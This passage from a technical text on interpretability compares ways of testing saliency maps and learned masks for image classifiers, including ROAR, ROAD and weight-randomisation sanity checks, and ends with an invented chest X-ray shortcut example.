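These scores are partly circular for learned masks. A deletion mask is optimised to minimise the class probability after removal, and the deletion score is an average of class probabilities after removal. Singh and Namboodiri's objective is even closer to these metrics because it sums the class scores for kept and removed regions of 20 sizes. A good score therefore shows mainly that gradient descent worked, just as high training accuracy shows that a classifier fitted its training examples. On deletion alone, worse masks can even score better, as they did when Qi and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty from I-GOS.

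We can make the test less circular by scoring a mask under different conditions from those used to learn it. Fong and Vedaldi did this in the removal test described earlier. They learned masks with blur, simplified them, and found that replacing the pixels with a constant colour or noise also lowered the class probability.

Fong and Vedaldi's results are good evidence that their masks hadn't just fitted fine patterns or blurred pixels. They simplified the masks at 20 thresholds from 0 to 0.95. The low thresholds are the informative ones because the removed region grows with the threshold, and removing most of a photograph will destroy almost any prediction.

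The test held out only the removal operator. GoogLeNet was the only classifier, so the masked regions may not matter to another network. The photographs came from ImageNet, so a mask highlighting the spoon in the chocolate-sauce image would pass easily. The test also did not compare the masks with random regions of the same size.

### Retraining on masked images: ROAR

A fixed classifier's output on a masked image may fall because evidence is gone or because the image is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

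1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones couldn't replace. The comparison is with removing random pixels.

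An ordinary ResNet50 was 0.5% accurate on ImageNet photographs after a random 90% of each was removed. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on complete photographs. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the altered images, which still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative. They removed features in the order given by the worst ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone.

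On three image datasets, the gradient map, integrated gradients and guided backprop did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did far better. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages such maps, did worse than a single map.

ROAR takes a lot of computation for learned masks because it needs a mask for every training image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and Qi and colleagues measured 17 seconds per image for an ordinary mask, so one graphics card would take about 250 days to produce them all. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on the much smaller CIFAR-10 and included extremal perturbations, which did well, as did Grad-CAM and two information-bottleneck methods. With integrated gradients, by contrast, accuracy didn't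 drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

### What ROAR measures

The masks explain the original classifier, but the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the mask may still be correct. In the dataset where every image shows two identical copies of a picture, a correct mask for the classifier that uses the left copy covers the left half. With that half removed, a retrained network learns to use the right half and loses no accuracy, so the test makes the correct mask look uninformative.

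For this reason, *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. That seems right, and it makes ROAR more useful for learning which features indicate the class than for explaining a particular network.

ROAR can also give a good score to a mask that encodes the label. In the three-coin example, $x_3$ determines whether the label usually follows $x_1$ or $x_2$. One selector keeps only whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ matters, which hides the role of $x_3$. If we remove the feature it selected and retrain, the new model has only $x_3$ and the irrelevant coin, so its accuracy is 50%, the best possible ROAR result. The selection that correctly includes $x_3$ does no better. A selector that always picks $x_1$ cannot encode the label in its choice, but it scores worse because the new model is still 70% accurate.

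Some researchers reverse the test and retrain on the selected pixels alone. This directly rewards masks that encode the digit in their choice of pixels, since that code would give the retrained network nearly perfect accuracy. Carter and colleagues' retrained networks seem to have benefited from predictions leaked in this way.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the outline of each animal, removing those pixels from a picture of a giraffe leaves a giraffe-shaped hole, from which a retrained network can recognise the animal. Accuracy then stays high after the removal, which in this case counts against the map.

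Compact holes also have an advantage because a network can learn to fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, as the 63.5% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels suggests, but can't fill in the middle of a large hole. Smooth maps remove whole neighbourhoods, so they may score well even if they are no more accurate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing alone brought the maps of one information-bottleneck method level with Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to blurriness. Most learned masks have a smoothness penalty, which could explain part of their success under ROAR.

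### Plausible replacements: ROAD

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD ("remove and debias"), a test that avoids retraining. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the holes harder to recognise, and then runs the original classifier. Trędowicz and colleagues used this replacement in their test with 10% of the pixels, described earlier.

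The paper ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, replacing removed pixels with the noisy average both times. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 when the least important pixels were removed first and 0.84 when the most important were removed first. So if the replacement blends in well, retraining changes the ranking little and a user can skip it.

This agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct, because both versions use the same replacement. If an important pixel resembles its neighbours, ROAD restores it almost perfectly, so it looks unimportant. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the blurriness bias in ROAD as well.

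ROAD has one clear advantage over ROAR for a question about a particular model, because it tests the classifier that the mask is meant to explain.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the classifier while keeping the image the same. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map.

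"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recomputes the maps. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, though it can still only guess on new images. It then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

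Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backprop hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The signs of the values in integrated gradients and gradient times input became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had random weights. Both methods multiply by the input, so the map retains some of the picture whatever the weights are. On handwritten digits, for example, the black background always gets a value of zero.

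A map that stays the same when a network's weights are randomised can't help to debug that network. Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights. An adversarial mask would probably pass easily too, since it depends on very particular weights.

A saliency method can also fail a sanity check because of the choice of images. If every photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps from very different networks may all mark that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backprop highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed the check.

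Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient-based maps but not learned masks. Trędowicz and colleagues have since run the weight test on SEAMS, using 100 ImageNet photographs. They randomised every parameter of the network and learned new masks with the same settings. The table shows the result alongside their comparisons of masks for the class probability. Overlap is the area where both masks exceed 0.5, divided by the area where either does.

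| Masks compared | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained network, different random seeds | 0.84 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
| Two different trained networks | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Trained network and fully randomised network | 0.28 | 0.04 |

They conclude that SEAMS isn't simply acting as an edge detector, and the low overlap supports this. But a preservation mask can pass this test easily. A random network probably gives nearly the same class probability for every image, so almost any mask preserves that probability and only the size penalty guides the optimisation. Randomising a few layers at a time, or training on shuffled labels, would be a harder test, but they report neither.

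In the last two rows, a trained network's masks correlate no more strongly with another trained network's masks than with a random network's. Some of the similarity between trained networks may therefore come from the photograph or the optimisation. But the overlap is three times as high between two trained networks as between a trained and a random one, which suggests that trained networks share some evidence. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images.

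### When the tests disagree

Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 survey that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With that much disagreement, the top-ranked method can easily depend on the choice of test.

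In Trędowicz and colleagues' results, the ranking of methods depends on the test. They evaluated ten methods on ViT-B/16, using the same maps and photographs for both of their main tests. LeGrad, a gradient method for transformers, ranked fourth when they replaced the least important pixels with the average colour, but eighth under ROAD with 10% of the pixels kept. Integrated gradients went from eighth to fourth. SEAMS ranked first in both tests, but not when they removed the most important pixels first.

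Trędowicz and colleagues also restricted an adversarial attack to the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of photographs with SEAMS's pixels and 98.8% with those of integrated gradients. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that SEAMS selects more stable evidence, but the classifier may depend less on the pixels SEAMS selects. By the logic of the deletion score, integrated gradients did better. The arrows in their table also mark a higher success rate as better, although the text favours a lower one.

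### A test with known answers

The tests themselves are easier to judge on data for which the right answer is known. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, built 21 small datasets whose labels follow AND, OR and XOR rules. An XOR rule is true when exactly one input is true. Most of the datasets also contain inputs that have no effect on the label, and a good map should never rank one of these above an input that the rule needs.

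They compared 14 saliency methods, none of them a learned mask, and trained 404,880 small networks. Their main results use only networks with perfect test accuracy. They also handled negative scores in whichever way worked best for each method. Even so, every method made frequent mistakes. Integrated gradients did best, but on 24.6% of inputs it scored at least one necessary feature no higher than an irrelevant one. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did worst, making the same mistake on 52.6% of inputs.

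They then hid everything that scored no higher than the top irrelevant input and retrained. This test can go wrong because the map's choice of which features to show can itself reveal the label. Suppose the label is "$x_1$ and $x_2$", and a map keeps one feature per input. For $(1,1)$ it keeps $x_1$, and for the other three inputs it keeps a feature whose value is 0. A retrained network can learn that a visible 1 means true and a visible 0 means false, and it will always be right, even though a visible 1 alone doesn't determine the label, since the hidden feature could be 0.

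Schwenke and Atzmueller measured this by comparing the retrained networks' accuracy with what the visible features logically determine. The networks scored 22 to 54 percentage points higher, depending on the method. Much of this gap came from sensible guessing about the hidden features, but 3.5 to 21 points remained after accounting for that. Ordinary saliency maps can therefore encode the label even when no selector has been trained to do so.

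Which methods did best again depended on the measure. Guided Grad-CAM was close to the best at ranking necessary features above irrelevant ones, but tied for last when its average scores were used as the weights of a simple classifier. Ordinary Grad-CAM showed the reverse pattern.

These results come from tiny networks and artificial rules, so the percentages won't carry over to photographs. The known answers also describe the rule and only partly describe the network. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that a network can give the right class every time while an irrelevant input still shifts its numerical output slightly. A map that highlights that input isn't wrong about the network. Their evidence that retraining picks up encoded labels is stronger, because it relies on what the visible features can logically determine.

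### Matching the check to the failure

Since no single score covers every failure, it makes more sense to start with the suspected failure and choose what to change.

| Suspected failure | What to change | Result that points to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the network on one image | Starting point and removal operator | The mask moves, or its effect disappears with a new replacement |
| Dependence on one classifier | Random seed used to train the classifier | Masks differ more between retrained copies than between runs on one copy |
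| Habit of a mask predictor | Optimise a mask for the same image separately | The optimised mask marks another region and meets the objective better |
| Label encoded in the mask | Network that predicts from the kept features | The label model is much more accurate than an independent evaluator |
| Dataset artefact | Source of the images | The marked feature no longer goes with the label |

In this invented example, a classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from one hospital and gives one patient a 0.92 probability of having it. A deletion mask learned using blur highlights a patch of the left lung and a small metal tag near the shoulder. Radiographers at this hospital attach the tag when they scan a patient in bed.

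We first learn the mask again from five starting points, then replace the marked regions with grey and with noise. If the five masks agree and the probability falls to about 0.2 with every replacement, the mask is unlikely to depend on a quirk of the starting point or the blur. If it falls to 0.2 with blur but only to 0.85 with grey, the mask was probably exploiting something about blurred pixels. We also place grey patches of the same size at random elsewhere in the image. If these lower the probability to 0.3, the grey itself causes most of the drop. If some starting points produce masks that mark only the lung and others produce masks that mark only the tag, we compare their objective values. If the values are equal, the optimum isn't unique, and a single mask would have been misleading.

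Next, we train five copies of the classifier on the same data from different random seeds and learn masks for each. If all five mark the tag, the data probably lead any network of this type to rely on it. If only the original does, the mask can still correctly explain the classifier that the hospital uses, but we can learn little about pneumonia from it. We can also apply the original mask to the copies, because a copy whose own masks mark only the lung may still change its output when the tag is removed.

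If the hospital wants faster explanations, it may train a mask predictor. To test the predictor, we compare its masks for a sample of patients with masks optimised separately for each patient. If the predictor always marks the lungs, but the separate masks for bedside patients mark the tag and lower the probability further, then the predictor has learned where the evidence usually is and missed the exceptions.

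A selector trained together with a label model needs another check. Suppose the label model reaches 91% accuracy on the selected patches. We train an independent evaluator on randomly masked X-rays, as in EVAL-X, and run it on the same patches. An accuracy of 60% would suggest that the selector is encoding the diagnosis in its choice of patches, although we should first confirm that the evaluator works with so few patches. An accuracy of 89% would mean that the patches are informative. Those patches could include the tag, because it does predict pneumonia in this hospital.

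Only images from elsewhere can show whether the tag is an artefact. Suppose accuracy falls from 91% to 76% at a second hospital that doesn't use tags. The tag may be responsible, but the hospitals also differ in their machines and patients. To separate these explanations, we digitally remove the tag from the first hospital's images and add it to some of the second's. If adding it raises the predicted probability of pneumonia for healthy patients, the classifier uses the tag to predict pneumonia, and retraining on images without tags would be a sensible next step. If neither adding nor removing the tag changes the predictions, the fall in accuracy has another cause.

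Accuracy might also stay at 91%. That would be reassuring if the second hospital has no tags, since the classifier evidently doesn't need them. But if the second hospital also tags its bedridden patients, we would learn very little, because the tag would predict pneumonia there too. We would then need a third source, such as a clinic that tags every patient.
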